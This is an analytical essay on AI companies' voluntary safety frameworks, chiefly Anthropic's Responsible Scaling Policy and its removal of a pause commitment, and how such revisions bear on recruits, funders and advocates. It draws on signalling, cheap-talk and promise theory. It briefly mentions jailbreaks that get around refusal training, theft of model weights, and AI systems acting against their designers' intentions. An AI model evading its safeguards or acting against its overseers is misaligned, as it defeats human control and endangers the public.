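# How AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks influence recruits, funders and advocates, and what happens when the frameworks are revised

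## What the safety frameworks are and who relies on them

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company says how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These are risks of large-scale devastation, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help or an AI system causing destruction by acting against its designers' intentions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published their own by May 2024. Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early 2026 commentary on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

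No law required AI companies to have safety frameworks when they first wrote them, and each company can revise its own. Some people still say they took a job, gave money or offered political support partly because of these frameworks. Several companies have since changed their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a framework, dropped its commitment to stop training or releasing models if the necessary protections were not ready.

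### An if-then commitment, step by step

Most frameworks began from if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place first". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, works through a single example, a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon.

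The company first chooses a tripwire, an ability that triggers extra protection. Here the tripwire is advice good enough to give a malicious user a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model can supply that advice, the company may offer the model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined person from extracting it. This is hard because users keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of prompting a model that get around its training to refuse. The company must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can undo that training. A company that cannot do both should not release or even store the model, and should probably stop developing stronger models once the warning signs appear. A promise to stop in this way is called a pause commitment.

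A framework depends on the company knowing whether a model has reached the tripwire, which may never be clear. The direct test would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they produce a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Companies mostly use easier tests instead, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to manage the hard task, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had come to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but conceded that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

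### Why companies began publishing them in 2023

Much of the thinking came from METR (then called ARC Evals), an outside non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's policy and set out the general idea. METR wanted each developer to say which abilities would make further scaling (making AI systems more capable) unsafe, which protections it was counting on, how it would test for danger, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check this.

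These policies appealed for political as much as technical reasons, because people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept a rule that stopped work only when tests revealed danger. METR also expected companies to learn which protections to build first, and regulators to gain field-tested practices to draw on. It did not think voluntary promises would be enough. In October 2023 it reworded its passage on regulation after readers worried that METR seemed to offer these policies as a substitute for law.

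Anthropic says it hoped the policy would serve as a public target that pushed its growing staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also wanted to start a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company at the frontier leads its rivals to raise their standards. It hoped the tripwires would provide occasions and evidence for persuading governments and other developers to act, and that governments would be helping by the time the hardest protections were required.

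That account does not mention recruits, investors or donors. METR came closer to inviting people to rely on a framework. It wrote that adopting one should ideally be "a strong and reliable signal" of whether a developer would recognise danger and respond to it.

### The main frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is best known for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic summarised the levels in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were of no more practical use to an attacker than a search engine. Anthropic placed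 its own 2023 models at this level. ASL-3 began with systems that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. The company left ASL-4 and above to be defined later. Since October 2024, the term ASL has referred to a tier of protections matched to what a model can do, rather than to the model itself. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, is the ninth version in under three years.

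OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. It graded models from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one that still scored "critical". OpenAI published a revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, uses "critical capability levels" instead of grades. Its first edition was looser than the two earlier frameworks. The company would decide case by case which protections each level required, and if they were not ready, it would either pause work or add further protocols.

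In August 2026, OpenAI came close to having to apply one of its thresholds. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The rewrite would not necessarily weaken the framework, and OpenAI was also adding monitoring that required about 20% more computing. But anyone who had relied on the existing text learned that it could change just as it began to constrain the company.

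Governments helped spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the French company Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. According to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to identify the risks it would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". More organisations joined later.

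Companies complied unevenly with the Seoul promises. A late-2025 edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what companies have published, listed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, had welcomed the promises but warned that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them.

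California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules requiring large developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI address those rules in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and Anthropic still calls the RSP a "voluntary framework". The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades the companies, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks were fuller than before but had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

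### The safety community and its quarrel over frontier companies

The people most likely to care about such details are the researchers, funders, advocates and forum writers who work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, a group insiders call the safety community. This community overlaps with the companies it watches. For example, METR's 2023 paper acknowledges Holden Karnofsky's help with framing and language, and Karnofsky later led the work on the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which has no pause commitment.

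Members of this community have never agreed on whether people worried about AI should work for or fund a frontier company. Those in favour start from the belief that somebody will build frontier AI systems regardless. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On this view, an engineer who joins a careful company, or an investor who backs it, strengthens the careful developers in a race that is happening anyway.

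Opponents reply that the same engineer and money also make models more capable sooner and push rivals to hurry. They add that a reputation for caution can make things worse if it makes work that ought to stop look respectable. *On responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes an early complaint of this kind. It objects that the name "responsible scaling policy" assumes that scaling can be done responsibly and that a laboratory should continue by default.

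The disagreement is about how far one careful company can change what its rivals do, and whether it would really stop when stopping was expensive. A pause commitment addresses the second question by giving a worried recruit some assurance that the work will halt before it becomes too dangerous. It would hardly sway someone convinced that all frontier work is reckless, and people who think catastrophe is unlikely would not need it. If frameworks changed decisions, they probably did so mostly among people who feared the technology but could still imagine helping to build it.

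Three groups may consider the frameworks when making decisions: funders, advocates, and people choosing where to work, who include current staff deciding whether to stay as well as recruits. A framework's effect on where people work is easy to misread, because it can increase the number of safety staff by creating jobs, even if it persuades no one to apply. Anthropic has said that its security, red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) and interpretability teams, among others, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for ASL-3.

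Funders want different things from a framework. A charitable donor may want a company to pause when in doubt, while an investor may be relieved to see a costly promise dropped. Advocates decide whether to praise a company, support its policy proposals or cite its framework as a model for legislation. For example, the British press release on the Seoul summit includes approving statements from Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Making a statement is a smaller commitment than changing careers, and it is easier to reverse.

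### Influence, responsibility and the merits of revising

People arguing about revised frameworks tend to treat three questions as one, though each needs different evidence. Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in 2024 and now says the pause commitment persuaded her to join.

Relying on a safety framework here means making a decision one would not otherwise have made because one expects a commitment to be kept. A recruit who joined Anthropic may have admired its framework without relying on it, since she might have joined anyway for the research, the colleagues or the pay. Her own account is some evidence, but it is not enough to establish what she would have done if Anthropic had never published the framework.

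Whether the company was responsible for how she understood it depends on the wording and on what Anthropic's people told her and the public. The RSP had contained an escape clause from the start that let the company relax its restrictions, at first only in an extreme emergency. METR had recommended some flexibility of this sort, provided that a company using it said openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Yet Anthropic told the British government that the pause commitment was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional, that many people nonetheless took it as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

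Whether Anthropic was right to revise the policy is a separate question from whether the engineer would have gone elsewhere, and it depends on how the race between companies is likely to go. Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 version at first but came to support it on balance, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They could still fault Anthropic for the impression it had given. Someone else might think the old text was clear and the revision was a serious mistake.

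### Timeline

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework in beta.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies make the Seoul commitments.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI revises the Preparedness Framework.
- May 2025: Anthropic activates its ASL-3 protections.
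- 24 February 2026: Anthropic releases RSP version 3.0, without the pause commitment.
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra.
- 18 August 2026: News emerges that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework.
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI proposes a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

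## Why a promise that a company can change may still influence people

Economists have long studied when to believe a speaker whom nothing compels to keep their word, and they conclude that doing so can sometimes be reasonable. The engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 trusted a company in that position. Anthropic wrote the rules, judged its own compliance and could rewrite the rules whenever its board agreed. She could have read in the policy itself that the company might amend it.

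### When cheap talk is worth believing

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates when such a message can be informative with the example of a firm, Rayco, that wants to match an applicant, Sally, to either a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in a job that is too easy for her and overwhelmed in one that is too demanding, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays more, she would claim to be able either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

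A pause commitment seems to give recruits little evidence of whether the company would actually stop. The company has a better idea of that than they do, and a company that would never stop has the same reason to publish the commitment, because it also wants to hire talented safety researchers.

The two sides' interests do overlap a little, however. A company that intends to keep racing regardless has some reason to avoid hiring people who will revolt when it does. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Crawford and Sobel for such mixed cases. Sally's ability is now a point on a scale, *t*, and she would like Rayco to think it is slightly higher, *t + b*. Rayco can't rely on precise claims, because Sally would exaggerate, and if Rayco allowed for that, she would exaggerate more. Broad claims can still be informative. If Rayco distinguishes only a few bands of ability, Sally can exaggerate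 only by claiming a higher band, which may land her in a job she cannot do, so she tells the truth. The smaller *b* is, the finer the bands can be. By the same reasoning, a recruit might learn from a framework that a company takes catastrophic risk fairly seriously, but learn little from the exact threshold at which the company says it would pause.

Pledges between rival companies raise a further problem, because a company can gain from being believed even if it doesn't plan to keep its pledge. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two hunters. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, he gets nothing, while the other catches rabbits without competition and gets 8. A hunter who says "I plan to hunt stag" will want to do so if the other believes him and joins in. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would say the same, since he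 gets 8 instead of 7 if the other goes after the stag. Likewise, a company that means to carry on would be glad to see its rivals pause. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk is useless here, though Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would still help. They also note that real people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should.

Talk helps even less if the rivals do not want a joint halt. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of the RSP, thinks this is true in AI. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

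### What a signal has to cost

People may still learn something from a costly action when they can't learn it from talk. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, described two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2, whom the employer cannot tell apart. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would have 0.5 left after studying, but gets 1 without studying, so doesn't study. The more productive worker has 1.25 left after studying, so studies. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two kinds of worker perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If studying cost both kinds the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would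 learn nothing.

A reckless company can write a framework about as easily as a careful one, so publication alone fails Spence's test. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this weakness "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Carrying out a framework is harder to fake. Anthropic's filters against weapons-related questions, for example, sometimes block innocent customers, and running the filters requires many departments to cooperate. A company that wanted such protections anyway minds these burdens less than one that considers the protections a nuisance, so a recruit can infer more from seeing a company accept the burdens than from reading its framework.

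Spence chose to study job applicants because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, so the cost of a signal has to make it credible. He mentioned only in a footnote that applicants also know too little about employers. But employers hire repeatedly, and a company that disappoints this year's recruits may have trouble attracting next year's.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, applied these ideas to AI in October 2023. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. Large investments in testing facilities are "sunk costs", which the company pays at the start. Public commitments to test AI models are examples of "tying hands". A pause commitment also ties hands, because it places little burden on the company until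 the company wants to break it. The recruit therefore has to guess at the penalty for breaking it, which no company has yet faced.

### Tying one's hands, and wanting them free

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how a person might create such a penalty on purpose. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so his claim has become true. Schelling also pointed out that the seller can undermine this device by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to cancel the bet.

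A company can release itself from a voluntary framework without anyone else's agreement, but it can still stake its reputation on keeping its promise. Schelling thought reputation was sometimes the only means of commitment available. This works only if outsiders know both what the company promised and what it did. Anyone can read a framework, but far fewer people can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company usually runs the tests and the results may be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with biology.

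Schelling also wrote that a negotiator who simply backs down may expose the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side doubt the next one. The negotiator therefore looks for an excuse, preferably "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". An escape clause or a vague threshold makes such an excuse easier to find.

A company may later want to retreat from a promise it made sincerely. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why with the example of patents. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government that always did what was best from that point on would refuse the patent. Inventors would foresee this and invent less. Economists use the term time inconsistency for this problem, in which a promise that is worth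 making may no longer be worth keeping when the time comes.

In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, *x₁* and *x₂* are what people do now and later, *π₂* is the policy the government chooses later, and *S* is a measure of welfare that everyone accepts. A government that chooses *π₂* afresh when the time comes treats *x₁* as settled. It therefore ignores this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

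The part before the brackets measures how much people change what they do now because they anticipate the later policy. The part inside measures how much that change affects welfare, both directly and through what people do later. Ignoring the term is harmless only if one of these parts is zero.

For a safety framework, *x₁* is the engineer's decision to join and *π₂* is whether the company pauses. By the time a pause falls due, she has already moved and worked there for two years. Pausing can no longer influence her decision to join, and the company may lose its lead if it pauses. Anthropic could therefore have made the promise sincerely, gained from it, and later sincerely decided that keeping it would do harm. People who see this happen learn from it. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* makes the general point that the public may come to discount the statements of policymakers who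 are free to renege.

Time inconsistency is only one possible reason for a revision. Kydland and Prescott showed that it can arise even if nobody learns anything new, whereas Karnofsky says that Anthropic changed the RSP mainly because experience had revealed design flaws. A recruit can hardly tell from outside which explanation is true, because a company that just found its promise burdensome could also say it had discovered design flaws.

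### Who can make breaking a promise expensive

Public anger is the most obvious penalty for breaking a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the threat of it made companies keep their word. Karnofsky sees a drawback in the same anger, because it makes companies afraid to admit mistakes and repair policies that are not working. Anger strong enough to hold a company to a good promise will therefore also discourage it from changing a bad one.

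Employees who object to a company dropping its pause commitment can argue internally, resign, or warn their friends not to apply. Those who joined because of the commitment are the most likely to object, so each such recruit makes it a little harder to drop and a little safer for the next recruit to trust. This effect could collapse quickly, because one employee's protest achieves little unless others join in, and each of them has a salary and shares to consider.

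In February 2025, Karnofsky began pushing for what became version 3.0, which Anthropic released a year later. He cites the long effort as evidence that the company could not revise its policy whenever it liked. The delay does suggest that the commitment was hard to drop, though Anthropic eventually dropped it.

Regulators can require companies to follow the frameworks they publish and penalize those that don't. That discourages a company from quietly ignoring its framework, but does much less to stop it from openly changing the framework first. Regulators may also lose interest in what a company recommends. Karnofsky accepts that some may dismiss Anthropic's proposals for the whole industry as empty talk, now that the company does not plan to follow them on its own. He suggests that others may conclude they cannot leave safety to the companies.

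### What Karnofsky wanted and why Habryka objects

These penalties matter less if nobody designed the frameworks to bring about a pause. Karnofsky says he had three goals when he helped METR with the idea in 2023. He wanted frameworks to act as forcing functions by setting public targets that would hurt or embarrass a company that missed them. He wanted them to serve as a testbed for regulation, because he thought governments could more easily require what companies already do. And he hoped that tests tied to specific dangers would build shared knowledge of how risky the models were becoming.

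Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. He thought a few companies far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat, but his other goals did not depend on this.

Karnofsky's best evidence that such a promise can push a company to act concerns jailbreaks. He believes that Anthropic's defences against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons would be weaker without something like the RSP, because building them took work from teams that had other priorities. The next level of protection went worse. Staff generally understood it to mean keeping model weights safe from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years except by pausing or something close to it, and the work lost its urgency. He also felt enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models had not reached the threshold, because the policy would have required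 a pause or slowdown if they had. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. But a promise that depends on the company's own test results gives it a reason to interpret them in its favour, and that reason gets stronger as the promise gets stricter.

Karnofsky gave this account while defending a change he had led. METR's 2023 paper only partly supports it, because METR asked developers there whether they were prepared to pause, and a reader could reasonably have seen the answer as more than a way to motivate staff.

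Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objects that a promise one can freely change is not a commitment. The RSP listed the conditions under which Anthropic would pause, but Habryka thinks it left out the most important one, that the company's leaders would still have to think pausing was a good idea then. thezvi quotes Habryka calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word.

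Recruits could still have learned something from Anthropic's RSP, although the company's power to change it is a good reason to doubt that it was as binding as a contract. Schelling noticed that the parties to a negotiation often cannot tell how strong a commitment is, and Anthropic's staff seem to have been in that position. Drake Thomas, an employee quoted by thezvi, says that no version of the policy was particularly clear about how to read a "commitment" or what the stakes of violating one were. Recruits could therefore only estimate how likely the company was to stop development.

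### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A recruit values joining at +10 if the company would stop when its work became unsafe, and at −20 if it would not. Her next-best job is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the company would stop, the expected value of joining is

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20.

Joining is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is above two-thirds. She reads the framework, allows for the company's freedom to amend it, and estimates *p* at 80%. Joining then has an expected value of +4, so she joins.

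Now suppose the promise holds only if rivals match it, and the chance of that is 30%. The 80% now applies only if rivals match the promise, so the chance that the company stops falls to 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, and the value of joining falls to −12.8. Joining would have a positive value only if the chance of rivals matching the promise exceeded 83%. The condition may look like a technicality, but it can matter far more to her than any remaining doubt about the company's sincerity.

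Whether she relied on the framework depends on what she would have believed without it. If she would have put the chance of stopping at 50%, joining would have been worth −5, so the framework changed her decision. If she would have put it at 70%, joining would have been worth +1, so she would have joined anyway, though the framework made her more comfortable.

People who valued the outcomes differently would need different odds. Someone who stood to gain 10 but lose only 2 would join if the chance of gaining were above one in six, and could almost ignore the pause commitment.

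The calculation also changes after she joins. If she would lose 15 by leaving, counting shares, friendships and time spent looking for work, she would stay in a job worth −12.8 to her, although she would never have accepted it on those terms. The promise could still have mattered to her even if she stayed. But by staying, she would remove one of the penalties that made the company's promise believable.

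### Promises, intentions and predictions

In making this calculation, the recruit treats the company's words as evidence about the future. People who feel betrayed by the revision think they were given more than a prediction. "We will not train the next model until the protections are ready" could be a prediction, a statement of intent or a promise, and the speaker has different duties in each case.

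A company that only predicts it will have the protections in time has done nothing wrong if it judged the evidence carefully but was mistaken. If it states an intention, it must mean it at the time, but it may change its mind for good reasons. A promise gives the other person a claim that only they can waive, so the company cannot cancel it just by changing its mind.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that this claim arises because people want to be assured of what others will do, and a promise gives them that assurance. In outline, suppose a speaker deliberately leads a listener to expect something, knows that the listener wants to be sure of it, speaks in order to assure them, and has good reason to think this has worked. If both understand all this, the speaker must do the thing unless the listener releases them or there is some special justification.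 A warning in good time is not enough, because the listener wanted the thing done.

A document on a website does not fit this description well. The company does not know most of the readers or what each of them wants to be sure of, and Anthropic reserved the right in the RSP to change it. At most, a reader could claim that Anthropic made a narrower promise to follow the policy while it was in force, change it openly and not change it lightly. An employee who tells a hesitant applicant that the company really would stop comes much closer to Scanlon's case, because the employee knows what the applicant wants to hear and why.

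Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), argue that Scanlon's account is circular. The listener feels sure because she thinks the speaker now has an obligation, but the speaker has no obligation until the listener feels sure. They avoid the circle by appealing to a social practice of promising, whose rules exist before the speaker promises anything. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether "commitment" had a settled meaning in safety frameworks. Thomas's description suggests that it did not, but the word has a fairly clear meaning everywhere else, and Anthropic chose to use it.

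### When a false impression creates a debt

A company can have duties to people even if it made them no promise. Scanlon separately defends a duty to take care not to raise reasonable but false expectations when others stand to lose a lot by acting on them. Someone who has raised such expectations, deliberately or through negligence, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Unlike a promise, this duty does not always require doing what the other person expected, and an early warning may be enough.

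People who relied on a mistaken impression of a company's commitments have a stronger or weaker claim against it depending on how much it contributed to that impression, whether it knew people were acting on it, and how easily it could have corrected them. thezvi argues that all three considerations count against Anthropic, because people in the safety community once believed it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. thezvi says Anthropic at the very least should have known that people were making major life decisions based on this belief, and sees no sign that anyone corrected them. Karnofsky accepts that the RSP made it easy to think Anthropic had committed to pause even if other companies did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Thomas says the text of the first version and many employees' statements made the commitments sound more ironclad than they proved,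 and calls this poor judgement.

People who hear a promise are also responsible for checking how firm it is. A recruit who read that the policy could change but didn't ask how likely that was has a weaker complaint than one who asked and was told the warning was only a formality. Someone who never believed the policy can still criticise Anthropic for breaking its word, but did not lose anything by relying on it.

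The date an engineer joined may matter most. Thomas recalls that discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to Anthropic's staff as early as January 2025. An engineer who accepted a job in 2024 may have heard an honest account of a plan that later changed, but one who accepted in the autumn of 2025 was relying on a pause commitment that people inside the company were already working to remove. Anthropic could hardly announce every draft, since many are never adopted. But if a recruit asked whether the commitment was likely to last, anyone who knew of the discussions should have answered honestly.

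## What the frameworks promised and how revisions changed them

Recruits who joined Anthropic in different years would have read different promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the spring of 2024, the policy included a commitment to pause. A year later, it still did, but Anthropic had added a footnote saying it might lower its protections if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without similar protections. By the spring of 2026, the policy contained no general commitment to pause.

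The table follows four parts of the policy through its nine versions.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | Pause whenever protections fall behind the models | Pause training of equal or stronger models until ASL-3 security is ready | Delay only in two situations, both defined by what competitors do |
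| Escape clause | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | A rival reaches a threshold without equivalent protections | No separate clause, because the costliest protections are now recommendations to the industry |
| Security of model weights | ASL-3 stops most non-state thieves and makes theft expensive for states | ASL-3 leaves out targeted state attacks and, from May 2025, insiders with access to the weights | ASL-3 stays, and security against states becomes a recommendation |
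| Amending the policy | Board approves and Anthropic publishes first; most changes "incremental" | Board approves and Anthropic publishes first, with a changelog | Board approves, and Anthropic may publish on the day the change takes effect |

### How a pause was meant to work

In version 1.0 Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for a model's level. To know when that had happened, it would test a model during training each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute measures the computing power behind a model, counting better training methods as if they were extra computing. Anthropic aimed to make the tests cautious, so that a model would trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could grow fourfold,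 trigger the next, and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

If a model triggered a test and the stronger protections were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it would stop training and investigate. It could resume if it decided the test had been too cautious, but only after writing a new test and amending the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, and senior executives would consider whether to delete them.

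Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. It described the main ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. A recruit who read this had good reason to think the company had planned for the real possibility of a pause.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment and made one part stricter. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was well below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. But managers gained more options short of a pause. If the ASL-3 protections were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that failed too, Anthropic would withdraw the model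 or delete its weights, though it expected to do this rarely. It would still pause the training of any equally capable or stronger model until it had ASL-3 security.

Version 2.0 dropped the promise about finances, and the changelog does not mention this. Anthropic did announce that it was giving up the sixfold margin, because it thought the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post that compared the two versions, judged the new text "slightly worse" than an old rule about models already in use. Under that rule, Anthropic would have stopped supplying new customers if a model turned out to be more capable than its tests had suggested.

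### From a rogue state to a careless rival

Version 1.0 allowed one exception. In an extreme emergency, Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, if AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, described this as "a narrow case".

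An ordinary competitor would not have qualified. In a footnote to the same document, Anthropic said it would judge how dangerous a model was by comparing it with existing sources of knowledge such as search engines, but not with other companies' language models. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each company could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to another's.

In version 2.0 Anthropic replaced the emergency with a much more likely event. It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total danger. It no longer had to consult governments first, but would instead acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in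 persuading the US government to regulate.

This is close to the reasoning Anthropic ruled out in 2023. If several companies adopt it, two developers approaching the same threshold without protections could each cite the other as a reason to continue, and each would be correct that stopping alone would remove only part of the danger.

The footnote gave Anthropic no new legal freedom, since its board could already amend the policy, but readers could learn from it how the board might use that power. It was probably the most important change in version 2.0 for a recruit trying to estimate whether the company would stop. Yet it does not appear in the changelog, which describes the changes Anthropic considered most notable. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said the company was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.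 A recruit who read the announcement but not the footnotes would have missed the condition.

### Which thieves the security standard covered

A company that has promised to pause if its protections are inadequate can avoid pausing by improving them or by lowering the standard for what counts as adequate. Anthropic promised in 2023 that before training an ASL-3 model, it would secure the weights so that criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states could not do so "without significant expense".

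A year later Anthropic excluded from the standard state programmes that targeted it specifically, along with about ten non-state groups of similar strength. The standard still covered state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. In the changelog, Anthropic said it had "clarified" which attackers the standard covered, but it had dropped, without replacing it, an earlier promise that stealing its weights would at least be expensive for a state that wanted them in particular.

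Anthropic next changed which insiders its policy excluded. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, still excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Six weeks later, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights, because the policy defines them as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

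Anthropic explained this change openly. It argued that the biological danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk. This argument is reasonable for biological risks. But Anthropic activated ASL-3 in the same month, and outsiders could not tell whether it had set the standard to match the danger or the defences it had ready.

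Version 2.2 still required at least ASL-4 security, enough to stop theft by states, for any future model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Version 3.0 replaced this requirement with a recommendation that the whole industry adopt security of roughly that strength.

### The rules for changing the rules

Anthropic's formal procedure for amending its safety framework has hardly changed since 2023. The board approves each amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help govern the company. The trust has never had a veto over amendments.

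Two details did change. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be small, such as an extra safety level or minor adjustments to its tests. That sentence was gone by version 2.0, which made the new escape clause a footnote to the amendment rule. Until 2026, Anthropic promised to publish a new version before any changes took effect. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires publication "prior to or on its effective date", so staff and outsiders who want to object may first see the final text when it is already in force.

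### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

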